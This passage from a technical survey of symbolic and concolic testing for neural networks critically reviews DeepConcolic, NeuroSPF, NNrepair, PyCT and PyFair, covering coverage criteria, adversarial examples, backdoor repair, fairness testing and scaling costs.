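The criteria so far all count neurons or groups of neurons, but a single neuron rarely represents anything a person would recognise. In 2021, some of DeepConcolic's developers gave the tool different targets, based on patterns that many neurons in a layer form together. In 2020, an overlapping group used the tool on neural networks inside a vehicle tracker to find out whether faults in the networks caused faults in the whole system.

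### From neurons to features

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that testing should work with the features a network has learned, because neurons have no clear meaning of their own. They summarise each layer in three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record every neuron's sum in the layer.
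2. Reduce these sums to a few features, each of which is a weighted combination of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights so that the first feature captures as much of the variation between inputs as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA), the alternative, looks for features that vary independently of each other.
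3. Cut each feature's range into intervals. The intervals can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of training inputs, or the cuts can go where training inputs are sparse. Two open-ended intervals can cover the values below and above anything seen in training.

A "feature" here is a statistical pattern, and neither PCA nor ICA checks that it means anything to a person.

The next step joins the features in a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables with probability tables. Each feature is a node with an arrow to every feature in the next layer. The tables record how often each feature falls in each interval on a test set, given the intervals of the features in the previous layer.

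Suppose the first layer has one feature, E, and the second has one feature, F, each cut into a low and a high interval. Ten test inputs might give these counts:

| | F low | F high |
|---|---|---|
| E low | 6 | 0 |
| E high | 1 | 3 |

Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the tests reach with at least some small probability, averaged over the features. It is 100% here because both features take low and high values. Feature-dependence coverage is the share of combinations across adjacent layers that the tests reach. It is 75% here because no test has E low and F high. Berthier and colleagues describe feature coverage as the counterpart of neuron coverage, and feature-dependence coverage as that of the MC/DC-style criteria.

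Feature-dependence coverage counts a combination as covered if it includes an interval that no test reaches. For example, if no test had F high, both combinations with F high would count as covered. This rule keeps the score from penalising the same gap twice. However, a test set can then reach 100% on this criterion while missing whole intervals. To avoid this, Berthier and colleagues also multiply the two scores together.

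### Solving for an input that reaches an interval

The test-generation loop is much the same as before. DeepConcolic picks an interval that the tests rarely or never reach, starts from the test whose feature value is closest to the interval's edge, and solves a linear program to find a nearby input whose feature value lies in the interval. Linear programming works here because PCA and ICA features are linear, so the interval condition is a pair of linear inequalities.

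In the toy network, let F be B1 + B3. F is a₁ − 3a₂ + 10a₃ in terms of the first-layer outputs, and it equals 11 at (0, 1). Suppose no test has put F between 4 and 8. If the first-layer neurons keep their states, F is −6x₁ + 11x₂. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by d each changes F to 11 − 17d, so the nearest input that puts F in this range is just past (0.176, 0.824), at a distance of just over 3/17.

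In practice, the new input often missed the interval, and sometimes it was further from the interval than the input it came from. Berthier and colleagues blame the loss of precision from reducing a layer to a few features. This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear feature is an exact function of the neurons' sums, so the inequalities for the interval lose no precision.

The printed constraints for ReLU suggest another cause. They require a neuron's output to be at least its sum and at least zero, but not to equal either. At (0, 1), A2's real output is 0, but the constraints also allow 1.1. F would then appear to be 7.7, which is inside the target interval, so the solver could return (0, 1) unchanged. If the tool solves the constraints as printed, some misses are inevitable. DeepConcolic's 2018 constraints avoid this problem by fixing each neuron's state.

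Max-pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each block of neurons, so the linear program similarly requires the neuron with that value to remain the largest in its block.

Berthier and colleagues tried two remedies for the misses. They kept valid inputs that missed their target, since rejecting them soon left the tool with no new starting points. They also added constraints that hold the layer's other features at their original values. Compared with 40 runs without these constraints, 40 runs with them seemed to bring new inputs closer to their targets overall. But the constraints did not noticeably change how much closer each input was to its target than its starting point had been, and they had barely any effect on a network with max-pooling.

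### Coverage, adversarial examples and time

The main experiments used two small MNIST networks. The first is about 98% accurate and has a convolutional layer of 5,408 neurons, a fully connected layer of 42 and an output layer of ten. The second adds a max-pooling layer. Berthier and colleagues took features only from the last two layers. They report 360 runs for each criterion, with up to 100 iterations per run and starting sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 images.

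Between 10% and 60% of the iterations produced a new test. Feature coverage rose in steps with long plateaus, because a test that moves towards an interval without reaching it does not increase coverage. The choice between PCA and ICA made no visible difference. Many feature-dependence runs stopped early, either because feature-dependence coverage had reached 100% while some intervals remained unreached or because the tool had tried every available pair of test and target.

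The runs found adversarial examples, mostly within the first 30 to 40 iterations and mostly when the intervals included values outside the training range. But Berthier and colleagues don't report how many they found or how long the runs took, so the results can't show whether features are better targets than neurons. They also argue, from a few example images, that their tests change the image in places that matter to the targeted feature, whereas tests for neuron-based criteria make fine-grained changes.

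The DeepConcolic tutorial by Berthier and colleagues gives some of the missing figures. It covers the Fashion-MNIST clothing network and a fully connected network that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from 561 measurements taken by a phone. Each run below started from 100 correctly classified inputs.

| Network | Criterion | Engine | Iterations | Coverage | Tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
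| Clothing | feature | linear program | 10 | 86.7% → 86.7% | 5 | 0 |
| Clothing | feature | pixelwise | 10 | 86.7% → 95.6% | 4 | 1 |
| Clothing | feature-dependence | linear program | 10 | 81.4% → 86.7% | 2 | 0 |
| Activity | feature | linear program | 100 | 40.0% → 40.0% | 74 | 0 |
| Activity | feature | pixelwise | 1,000 | 40.0% → 88.9% | 111 | 0 |

Only one of these 196 tests was adversarial. The tutorial also plots a larger sample for the activity network, without naming the criterion, in which 54 of 1,768 tests (about 3%) were adversarial. The linear program raised coverage in only one of its three runs, and its 74 tests on the activity network reached no new interval. These results are consistent with the problem of missed targets.

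The coverage figures for the activity network also need careful interpretation. The tool took 15 features from the network and cut each into three intervals, with the middle one spanning the entire range seen in training. A single input therefore always scores 33.3%, and 100 real inputs scored only 40%. Most of the increase to 88.9% came from pushing features beyond the training range. The tool filtered out apparent outliers, but it's unclear whether a phone could produce the remaining inputs.

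Reducing layers to features also discards a lot of information. On the clothing network, three features per layer captured 16.6%, 18.6% and 46.7% of the variation in the three layers. Berthier and colleagues consider this enough for generating tests, but a test set could cover every interval and still leave most of the layers' behaviour unexamined.

Working with features greatly reduces the number of targets. The clothing network has 26,916 neurons in its ReLU layers but only 45 feature intervals. The linear program gets no smaller, because it must still represent every neuron up to the target layer. Ten iterations for feature coverage took up to ten minutes, and ten for feature-dependence coverage took up to an hour with a commercial solver. The abstraction therefore improves scalability, as the 2021 paper claims, when measuring coverage, but much less when solving the linear program.

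### Testing a vehicle tracker

All these experiments evaluated only the network's label. In a real system, other components use the network's output, and they may correct its mistakes or make them worse. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a system that tracks vehicles in aerial video. Each frame covers about 35 square kilometres, the camera takes 1.25 frames per second, and a vehicle occupies fewer than 10 by 10 pixels.

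The system works in stages:

1. It aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one, combines them into a background image, and looks for pixels that differ from the background.
2. A convolutional network examines a small window around each candidate, using the current frame and the three before it, and decides whether the window contains a moving vehicle.
3. Where several vehicles may be close together, a second convolutional network estimates their positions.
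4. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's position from noisy measurements, predicts where the tracked vehicle should be. It then takes the nearest detection if that is close enough to the prediction.

If the filter finds no suitable detection, it continues from its own prediction. Its uncertainty grows, and so does the area in which it will accept the next detection.

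Sun and colleagues applied DeepConcolic only to the two convolutional networks, not to the Kalman filter. Using the MC/DC-style criteria, the tool generated small input distortions that made the networks miss vehicles. The tracker was most sensitive to several misses in a row, so each test distorted between one and four consecutive frames, starting between frame 5 and frame 20. Sun and colleagues then ran the whole system and compared the new track with the original.

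Some of the distorted tracks left the original path, so faults in the networks could become faults in the tracker. The effect depended on which frames were distorted. In one track, distorting frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than distorting frames 11 and 12. In other cases, the tracker returned to its original path because later detections and the filter compensated for the misses.

Distorting more frames didn't always move the track further from the original. In one example, distorting frames 9 and 10 moved it further than distorting frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the components other than the networks. One possible mechanism is that, after a gap in detections, the filter accepts the nearest detection in a wider area, which may belong to a different vehicle. A longer gap may end when the right vehicle happens to be nearest.

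They conclude that testing the networks in isolation isn't enough, because the rest of the system can suppress a network's faults and add uncertainty of its own. They call for tools that test the components both separately and together. The examples support this, since one recovered track is enough to show that a fault in a network needn't become a fault in the system.

The study presents example tracks but doesn't report how often either outcome occurs. It also doesn't report coverage or compare DeepConcolic with random distortions or a standard attack. Its formal definition of reliability limits how far a distorted track may deviate, but the results don't apply a particular limit. The comparison uses the tracker's own earlier output as the reference, although the data set includes hand-marked vehicle paths that could have shown which track was more accurate.

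### Supported networks and present use

DeepConcolic tests feed-forward classifiers. In the tutorial, Berthier and colleagues state that it doesn't support regression networks, which output quantities instead of labels. They suggest that it could be extended to these networks by setting limits on the output error to define when a result is wrong. The vehicle tracker's second network is a regression network, but Sun and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the tool to it.

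| | Supported in the 2021 version |
|---|---|
| Networks | feed-forward classifiers saved in the Keras H5 format |
| Layers for neuron-based criteria | only layers whose output comes from a ReLU |
| Layers for feature-based criteria | fully connected, convolutional, max-pooling, ReLU, dropout, flatten and reshape |
| Criteria | neuron coverage, MC/DC-style criteria such as sign-sign coverage, feature coverage, feature-dependence coverage |
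| Distances | L∞ and L₀ |

The same repository contains separate tools for recurrent networks and random forests. It also includes an experimental fuzzer, which changes inputs at random, but the developers hadn't yet combined it with the symbolic engine.

The way a network's layers are defined can make its neuron coverage figure meaningless. The activity network reached 99.4% coverage from a single input because its hidden layers include the ReLU instead of having it as a separate layer. DeepConcolic therefore checks only the outputs after the ReLU, which are never negative, and it counts zero as on. This means every hidden neuron counts as covered, whatever the input. After that single input, only three of the six output neurons remained uncovered.

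It's unclear whether anyone still maintains the DeepConcolic repository. The tutorial's installation instructions from March 2021 require Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2023, so a new user would probably have to recreate an old software environment or update the code. No study published from 2024 to 2026 seems to have run the tool. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still presents DeepConcolic as the framework for concolic testing of neural networks. However, it describes current concolic methods as working at the level of neuron activations, which doesn't fit the feature-based criteria that DeepConcolic has offered since 2021.

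## NeuroSPF and PyCT: running ordinary symbolic execution engines on network code

DeepCheck and DeepConcolic use analysis code written specifically for neural networks. Another option is to rewrite the network as an ordinary program and run an existing symbolic execution engine on it. NeuroSPF does this in Java and PyCT does it in Python. NeuroSPF can treat a network's weights as unknowns, and PyCT can analyse recurrent networks and Transformers.

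### A Keras network as a Java program

Java programs compile to bytecode, a list of simple instructions that an interpreter carries out. Symbolic PathFinder (SPF) is an engine whose own interpreter carries out the same instructions on symbols instead of values, as *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes. SPF can also run concolically.

*NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks built with Keras, a popular Python library, into Java programs. With each program, the tool writes files containing the weights, biases and layer sizes, and a settings file that specifies the solver and the range of the unknowns. The Java program handles weighted sums and ReLUs as DeepCheck's translation does. The tool supports fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers, ReLU and softmax.

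The user then writes a short program that marks the unknowns and adds an assertion. In outline:

```
image[15][15] = symbolic(image[15][15])
label = network.run(image)
assert label == 8
```

SPF looks for a path on which the assertion fails, and the solver (here Z3) finds a pixel value that makes the program take that path. Usman and colleagues tried this on one MNIST image of an 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found that changing the pixel from 0 to 218 makes the network classify the image as a 9.

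With one unknown pixel, trying all 256 brightness levels would have been faster. The reported timings show the Java program classifying 100 images in 0.2 seconds, so all 256 would take about half a second. Trying every combination would take about two minutes for two unknown pixels and about nine hours for three, so constraint solving becomes useful only with several unknowns.

They also timed how long each version takes to classify 100 images:

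| Network | Keras | Plain Java | SPF without changes | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | over 1 hour | 34.1 s |
| MNIST, second network | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2,424.3 s | 43.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 890,000 parameters | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | over 1 hour | 1,908.1 s |

NeuroSPF is faster than unmodified SPF because it reads the weight files with code that runs on the normal Java virtual machine instead of in SPF's slow interpreter. It still takes 19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 450 times as long as plain Java. Usman and colleagues caution that these times don't show how symbolic analysis scales, which depends on the number of unknowns and paths. They expect making every input symbolic won't scale.

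### Repairing a network by solving for its weights

NeuroSPF can mark a weight as unknown in the same way as a pixel. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses this to correct a trained network without retraining it. It selects a few suspicious weights in one layer and adds an unknown correction δ to each. The solver then looks for corrections that fix some misclassified inputs and preserve the behaviour on some correctly classified ones.

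The inputs are fixed, so the values the layer receives from earlier layers are known, and the constraints are linear in the corrections. Unknown weights in two consecutive layers would be multiplied together, making the constraints nonlinear.

NNrepair can repair the last layer or a hidden one. The correct label determines what the last layer's scores should look like, but a hidden neuron has no correct value, so Usman and colleagues infer one from activation patterns. They use decision trees to find combinations of on and off neurons shared by correctly classified inputs of a given label. If a misclassified input breaks the pattern for its true label, the tool treats the neurons in the wrong state as possibly faulty. From their incoming weights, it picks those that carry larger values for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones.

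Their example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. With p and q for the values after the ReLU, the network computes

- P1: −x₁ + 2x₂
- P2: 0.5x₁ + x₂
- Q1: 2p₁ − 1.5p₂
- Q2: −0.5p₁ + 3p₂
- score for label 0: −1.5q₁ + 2q₂
- score for label 1: 2.5q₁ + 1.5q₂

The input (1.5, 2) should get label 0, but both labels score 12.6875 and the network breaks ties in favour of label 1. On the inputs that the network correctly labels 0, Q1 is off and Q2 is on. Here Q1 is on, with a value of 0.875. NNrepair adds δ to the weight −1.5, which makes Q1's sum 0.875 + 2.75δ, so Q1 switches off if δ is about −0.318 or lower. The solver returns −0.4, which changes the weight to −1.9. Label 0 then scores 14 and label 1 scores 10.5.

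Usman and colleagues then show a last-layer repair on the input (0.6, 1), which should get label 1. The network from the first repair gives it label 0, with scores of 5.905 for label 0 and 5.625 for label 1. Raising Q2's weight in the score for label 1 from 1.5 to 1.6 corrects this. They present the input as a typical adversarial example, but the first repair caused the error. The original network classified the input correctly, with scores of 5.125 and 6.925. The first repair could change that result because its constraints cover only the inputs they include.

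In the experiments, NNrepair solves a separate problem for each label and then combines the resulting networks, for instance by voting or by averaging the corrections. Last-layer repair made five weights per label symbolic and mostly used five misclassified and five correctly classified inputs. With larger numbers, the solver often found no solution.

Usman and colleagues tested three kinds of fault: ordinary misclassification, a backdoor, and sensitivity to images altered by FGSM. The backdoor was planted by poisoning the training data so that the network classifies images with a white square in the corner as 7 (or "horse" on CIFAR-10). The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the change on clean images in brackets for the backdoor and FGSM faults.

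| Fault and network | Accuracy before | Hidden-layer repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, MNIST, first network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary errors, MNIST, second network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary errors, CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Backdoor, MNIST | 10.38% | +1.81 (−0.01) | +45.56 (−3.11) |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 15.89% | +0.81 (+0.02) | +3.77 (−0.61) |
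| FGSM images, MNIST | 28.37% | +3.87 (−4.15) | +10.40 (−3.14) |

NNrepair substantially reduced only one fault, the MNIST backdoor, and the repaired network still misclassified 44% of the images with the square. Hidden-layer repair for FGSM images lowered accuracy on clean images more than it raised accuracy on altered ones. On CIFAR-10, neither repair raised accuracy on FGSM images by more than 0.34 points.

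The gains on ordinary errors are tiny. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, 0.20 points is 20 images and 0.02 points is two. Each figure is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best result from several ways of combining the networks, judged on the same test images. Usman and colleagues say that users would need a separate validation set to choose the best combination.

Z3 solved each label's problem within a minute, but SPF took 15 to 60 minutes to generate the constraints. Using a general engine is much slower than necessary here, since each constraint needs only the values that enter the repaired layer, and Keras can compute those in a fraction of a second.

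### PyCT: a network as plain Python

PyCT is a concolic tester for Python programs. It replaces a chosen input with an object that holds the current value and a symbolic expression. Python lets an object define its own addition, multiplication and comparison, so ordinary code updates both parts as it runs. When the program compares such an object with another value, PyCT records the condition and queues its negation for the solver.

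When PyCT runs the earlier toy network at (0, 1) with x₁ as the unknown v, A1's sum becomes the pair (1, 4v + 1). The ReLU code tests whether the sum is negative. It isn't, so PyCT records 4v + 1 ≥ 0 and queues the alternative, 4v + 1 < 0. Five of the six neurons depend on x₁, so one run queues five alternatives.

The method works only while Python itself does the arithmetic. According to *ConcoLixir* (2026), calls to external libraries often return plain values without the symbolic expression. Keras relies on such libraries for its matrix multiplications, so Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, rewrote its layers as plain Python loops. Their version supports fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers, simple recurrent networks, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what information they keep.

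Recurrent networks usually use tanh and sigmoid, which have no branches, so Yu and colleagues added some:

```
def tanh(u):
    if   u == 0:   return formula(u)
    elif u >= 3:   return formula(u)
    elif u <= -3:  return formula(u)
    else:          return formula(u)
```

All four cases return the same result. The comparisons are there only to give PyCT conditions to reverse, so that it tries inputs where the neuron is at zero or near its limits.

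The formula for tanh uses the exponential function, which the solver can't handle. Yu and colleagues reduce the argument to the range from 0 to 1, where 1 + u < eᵘ < 1 + 2u. PyCT records this condition with eᵘ fixed at its current value. If u is 0.948, then eᵘ is about 2.58, and the condition holds for u between 0.79 and 1.58. Reversing the condition pushes u out of that interval on the next input. The exponential then returns a plain number, which ends the symbolic expression.

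As a result, PyCT can't track an unknown through more than one tanh. The MNIST recurrent network processes an image row by row through 32 units. With one unknown pixel, a run produced 284 constraints on average, or about nine per unit, which is consistent with the expression for that pixel lasting only one of the 28 steps.

### Success rates and time limits

Yu and colleagues tested four MNIST networks with accuracies between 96% and 99%. They attacked the first 100 test images, starting with one unknown pixel and retrying the failures with 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each attack could run for up to half an hour on the convolutional networks and an hour on the others. The table gives the cumulative percentage of images whose label changed.

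| Network | Parameters | 1 pixel | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Up to 32, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 678 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 33 | 53 | 6 |
| Larger convolutional | 2,418 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 46 | 73 | 3 |
| Simple recurrent | 2,282 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 45 | 62 | 12 |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 1 | 11 | 28 | 44 | 60 | 2 |

In every column except the last, PyCT used the pixels with the highest SHAP values. A SHAP value estimates how much an input contributes to the output by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other inputs. On all four networks, these pixels led to at least five times as many label changes as randomly chosen ones.

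PyCT can try the earliest branches first or the deepest first, and the choice also affected how often it succeeded. Earliest-first succeeded on 62 images with the simple recurrent network and 60 with the LSTM, compared with nine and four for deepest-first. On the small convolutional network, deepest-first did better, with 87 successes to 53. Yu and colleagues recommend deepest-first for convolutional networks when success matters more than speed. But on the larger convolutional network, it succeeded on 59 images, compared with 73 for earliest-first, which they suspect is due to the time limit.

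A fifth network, an LSTM with 939 parameters, decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing from 20 days of share prices. Changing one input altered its decision in 83% of cases, and changing up to four altered it in 97%. These changes aren't necessarily errors, because changing a single price can change the correct answer, which is "sell" after three days of rising prices and "buy" after three days of falling prices.

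PyCT never succeeded on the sixth network, a 53,301-parameter LSTM for film reviews. Yu and colleagues gave it 12 hours on each of seven reviews. A single run through the network took about 15 minutes on average with one unknown number and almost six hours with ten, and no run finished with 100.

### Transformers, and which branch to try first

A Transformer scores each position in a sequence against every position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Hong and colleagues rewrote this step in plain Python for PyCT. The softmax first subtracts the largest score in each row to prevent overflow, and the loop that finds this score creates the branches. Crossing such a branch marks the point at which a different position gets the most weight, but it doesn't switch the network to a different formula, because the subtraction doesn't affect the weights.

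Attention also makes some constraints nonlinear. Each score multiplies a number computed from one position by a number computed from another, so an unknown v can end up multiplied by itself. In the paper's small example, one reversed condition is 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which linear programming can't handle. The other, 12 > 6v + 6, is linear. The solver satisfies it with v = −3, which changes the label from 9 to 8.

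The PyCT experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 images per network, with one unknown input value and a time limit of 900 seconds. The comparison method was differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate changes and combines the better ones, using only the network's outputs.

| Network | Parameters | Label changes, PyCT | Label changes, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 |
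| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 75 | 33 |

PyCT succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and differential evolution succeeded in 11 where PyCT failed. The success rates are very high for a change to one input value. This may be partly because Hong and colleagues didn't exclude images that the networks already misclassified, so some changes may have corrected an error.

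Random values for the same input changed the label in only 1–5% of tests, which suggests that the solver contributes a lot. A stronger baseline would try every brightness level, as with the NeuroSPF example, because a single unknown has only 256 possible values in an ordinary image file.

Hong and colleagues also used SHAP values to choose which queued branch to solve first. They score a branch by the influence of the neurons it affects, minus a penalty for long path conditions. Four settings on the two-layer Transformer, with a limit of 1,800 seconds, show how much each part contributes:

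| Which branch first | Label changes out of 100 | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 56 | 467.7 s | 746 |
| Highest SHAP influence | 40 | 1,800.1 s | 1,029 |
| SHAP influence and short path combined | 60 | 230.1 s | 285 |
| Shortest path | 60 | 238.5 s | 258 |

They conclude that SHAP guidance makes the search more efficient. In the table, though, preferring short paths accounts for nearly all of the gain, and guidance by SHAP influence alone does worse than no guidance. The reported times also exclude the time spent computing the SHAP values.

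### Testing fairness with two copies of a network

Most tools in this field need a nearby labelled input to judge a test. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, avoid this by testing whether a network gives different labels to two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, age or sex. Any difference is a violation, whatever the correct label is.

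In a first experiment, PyCT ran directly on 25 fully connected networks, with the protected attribute as the unknown, and found violations in 23. Fairify, which searches for violations with constraints, found them in 19 within 1,800 seconds. The comparison slightly favours PyCT, which ran 30 processes in parallel and took longer than 1,800 seconds on two of the five networks where only it found violations.

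PyFair joins two copies of the network. The copies take the same unprotected attributes but separate protected ones, and the combined network outputs 1 if the two labels differ. The solver can therefore choose all the attributes instead of starting from a fixed person. PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 such networks. It also found them in three networks that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias, although these searches took four to seven hours each.

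PyFair can in principle prove that a network has no fairness violations by exploring every path. Huang and colleagues tested this on five networks that they made fair by construction, setting all weights from the protected attribute's input to zero. PyFair proved two of the five fair within 1,800 seconds, one of them in 1,798 seconds.

### Compared with the purpose-built tools

A general engine accepts any condition a user can program. That made it easy to test weights, recurrent networks and pairs of networks, none of which DeepCheck or DeepConcolic handles. Huang and colleagues point out that PyCT could also analyse a network together with the Python code around it. This would suit systems like the vehicle tracker. But neither tool runs the network's original code, so someone has to write a Java or Python version of every type of layer.

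The general engines also give the solver less useful constraints. DeepCheck requires the wrong label to have the highest score, and DeepConcolic searches for the nearest input that switches a neuron. PyCT's constraints for adversarial examples require only a new path, and it checks the label afterwards. In the toy network, reversing B2's condition allows any v from 2/17 up to 1 on that path. If the solver returns 0.3, the label changes, but if it returns 2/17, the label stays the same.

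Long expressions add to the computation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, each set of constraints for the larger convolutional network averaged 225 KB, even with a single unknown pixel. About ten kilobytes would be enough, because every condition on a given path simplifies to a constant and one coefficient, as in DeepCheck's arrays.

The solver handles this length fairly well. On the MNIST networks, solving one set of constraints took between 0.06 and 1.2 seconds on average. For the small convolutional network with eight unknown pixels, the averages imply that solving took about one minute of a seven-minute attack. Most of the remaining time was probably spent running the network symbolically, which was also the slow part of NNrepair.

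### Floating-point numbers treated as real numbers

The solvers in these tools generally work with real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and are rounded after almost every operation. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so a branch that tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3 is true when the program runs but false in the solver.

Translating the network also changes its numerical precision, because Keras normally uses 32-bit numbers while the Java and Python versions use 64-bit ones. The solver, the translated program and the original network can therefore each compute a slightly different sum for the same neuron.

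This matters most near the boundary between two paths, where solvers' solutions often lie. DeepConcolic's test for B2 in the toy network was (2/19, 17/19), which makes B2's sum exactly zero. Neither number has an exact floating-point form, so the computed sum could come out slightly negative and leave B2 off.

Hong and colleagues run the original network on each solution, which catches false successes. This check isn't possible when the solver finds no solution, and the floating-point version of the network may have an adversarial example on a path where the real-number version has none. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their fairness proofs to the network as the solver represents it, and say that the proofs don't automatically cover floating-point behaviour.

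*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes JET, a solver that runs on GPUs and calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. Sound interval arithmetic rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so rounding in the solver can't make it miss a solution. A proof about a deployed network would also have to account for rounding in the network itself, which can vary with the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

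## How the cost grows with network size

A symbolic test generator solves a series of constraint problems. Its total running time depends on the size of each problem, the number of unknown inputs, how long the solver takes, and the number of problems the tester wants solved. Problem size grows slowly with the network, but the number of problems can grow much faster, which makes thorough testing slow even for very small networks.

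### One linear program

The clearest measurements come from the 2019 paper on MC/DC-style criteria, in which Sun and colleagues timed the linear programs for sign-sign coverage (SSC) on three of their MNIST networks. They used a laptop and the commercial solver CPLEX. Each figure is an average over 100 runs. The table covers the largest network, with hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons.

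| Layers of the condition and decision neurons | Variables | Constraints | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| 2 and 3 | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| 3 and 4 | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| 5 and output | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

The calls for the other two networks fall within the same ranges.

In all twelve published sizes, the program has 786 + n variables and 3,138 + 2n constraints, where n is the number of hidden neurons up to and including the condition neuron's layer. Each hidden neuron adds one variable and two constraints, presumably one constraint for its weighted sum and one for its on/off state. Each of the 784 pixels seems to add four constraints, two for the distance and two for the range of pixel values. Even in the deepest program, 3,136 of the 3,894 constraints would then concern pixels.

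The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the constraints also get longer as layers get wider, because the equation for a neuron's sum has one term for each neuron in the previous layer. The deepest program contains about 82,500 weights. Doubling the width of every hidden layer would double the number of hidden neurons but quadruple the number of weights between hidden layers.

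Sun and colleagues conclude that the linear programs are lightweight and that their complexity increases linearly with depth. The program sizes support this, but the solving times are harder to interpret. From the first row of the table to the last, the number of hidden neurons in the program grows fivefold, the number of variables by 35%, and the solving time by 92%. The table covers at most 378 hidden neurons, so it's unclear from these data which of these trends would continue in a larger network. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the solving time won't grow exponentially, but it could still grow steeply.

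As a rough comparison, the clothing network from the 2021 DeepConcolic tutorial has about 70 times as many hidden neurons, and each iteration of the linear program for feature coverage took up to a minute, about 60 times as long as the slowest call in the table. This fits linear growth, but the match may be a coincidence because the hardware and the targets differed, and an iteration includes more than solving.

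### How many inputs are unknown

These linear programs treat all 784 pixels as unknown and still finish in under a second. DeepCheck made only one or two pixels unknown at a time, because it limited the number of pixels that could change. A solver can handle "no pixel changes by more than d" in a single linear program. "At most two pixels change" means choosing which two, and each choice is a separate problem:

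| Pixels changed | Possible sets in an MNIST image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | about 80 million |
| 4 | about 16 billion |

(The DeepCheck conference paper misprints the second figure as 306,946.) Gopinath and colleagues report how many pixels and pairs they tried but not the solving times. If each problem took a tenth of a second to solve, testing all the pairs in one image would take 8.5 hours, and testing all the triples would take about three months. The 741 pairs on DeepCheck's shortlist would take just over a minute, but they are only 0.24% of all pairs.

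DeepConcolic had a similar difficulty with the L₀ distance, which also counts changed pixels. Sun and colleagues left SSC with L₀ out of their 2018 experiments because the global optimisation method had too much overhead.

Engines that carry symbolic expressions through the whole program also slow down as more inputs become unknown, as PyCT did on the film-review LSTM. DeepCheck's attack on film reviews avoided much of this slowdown, even though changing 17 words makes 17 × 30 = 510 numbers unknown and the network has 1,792 ReLU neurons, compared with 30 in the image network. Gopinath and colleagues say they chose a linear programming library for these attacks for its scalability. Such a library can handle hundreds of unknowns when the path is fixed and the constraints are linear.

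### How many targets there are

The number of targets depends on the coverage criterion. The table below applies three criteria to the network with 378 hidden neurons. Sun and colleagues published times only for single solver calls, so the times in the table are calculated from the measurements above, assuming one call per target.

| Criterion | Targets | Estimated solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 378 | about 4 minutes |
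| SSC, ten largest weights per decision neuron | 3,120 | about 37 minutes |
| SSC, all pairs | 23,602 | about 4.75 hours |
| Every activation pattern | up to 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits | out of reach |

For neuron coverage, each target is one neuron, so the number of targets grows in line with the network. For SSC, each pair of adjacent layers contributes the product of their widths: 76 × 55 + 55 × 74 + 74 × 98 + 98 × 75 = 22,852 pairs of hidden neurons. The last hidden layer and the ten outputs add another 750. (The formula printed in the paper also counts pairs of a pixel and a first-layer neuron, which would bring the total to 83,186. But pixels don't switch on or off, and the paper's results by layer leave these pairs out.)

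Doubling the width of every hidden layer would double the number of targets for neuron coverage and almost quadruple the number for SSC. Each program would also be larger, so the total time for SSC would grow more than fourfold.

The estimate of 4.75 hours could be too high, because one new test can cover several pairs at once, or too low, because a call can fail and the tool then has to try another starting image. SSC reached 86.7% on this network, leaving about 3,100 pairs uncovered. Trying each of those from 100 starting images would take about 60 hours, so the tool could spend far more time on pairs it never covers than on those it does.

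The 3,120 pairs in the table come from a shortcut that Sun and colleagues propose. For each decision neuron, they keep only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights in absolute value, because these are likely to influence it most. On their ten MNIST networks, SSC and the share of tests that were adversarial both stayed within about four percentage points of the results from testing all pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest using the shortcut as a fast first pass.

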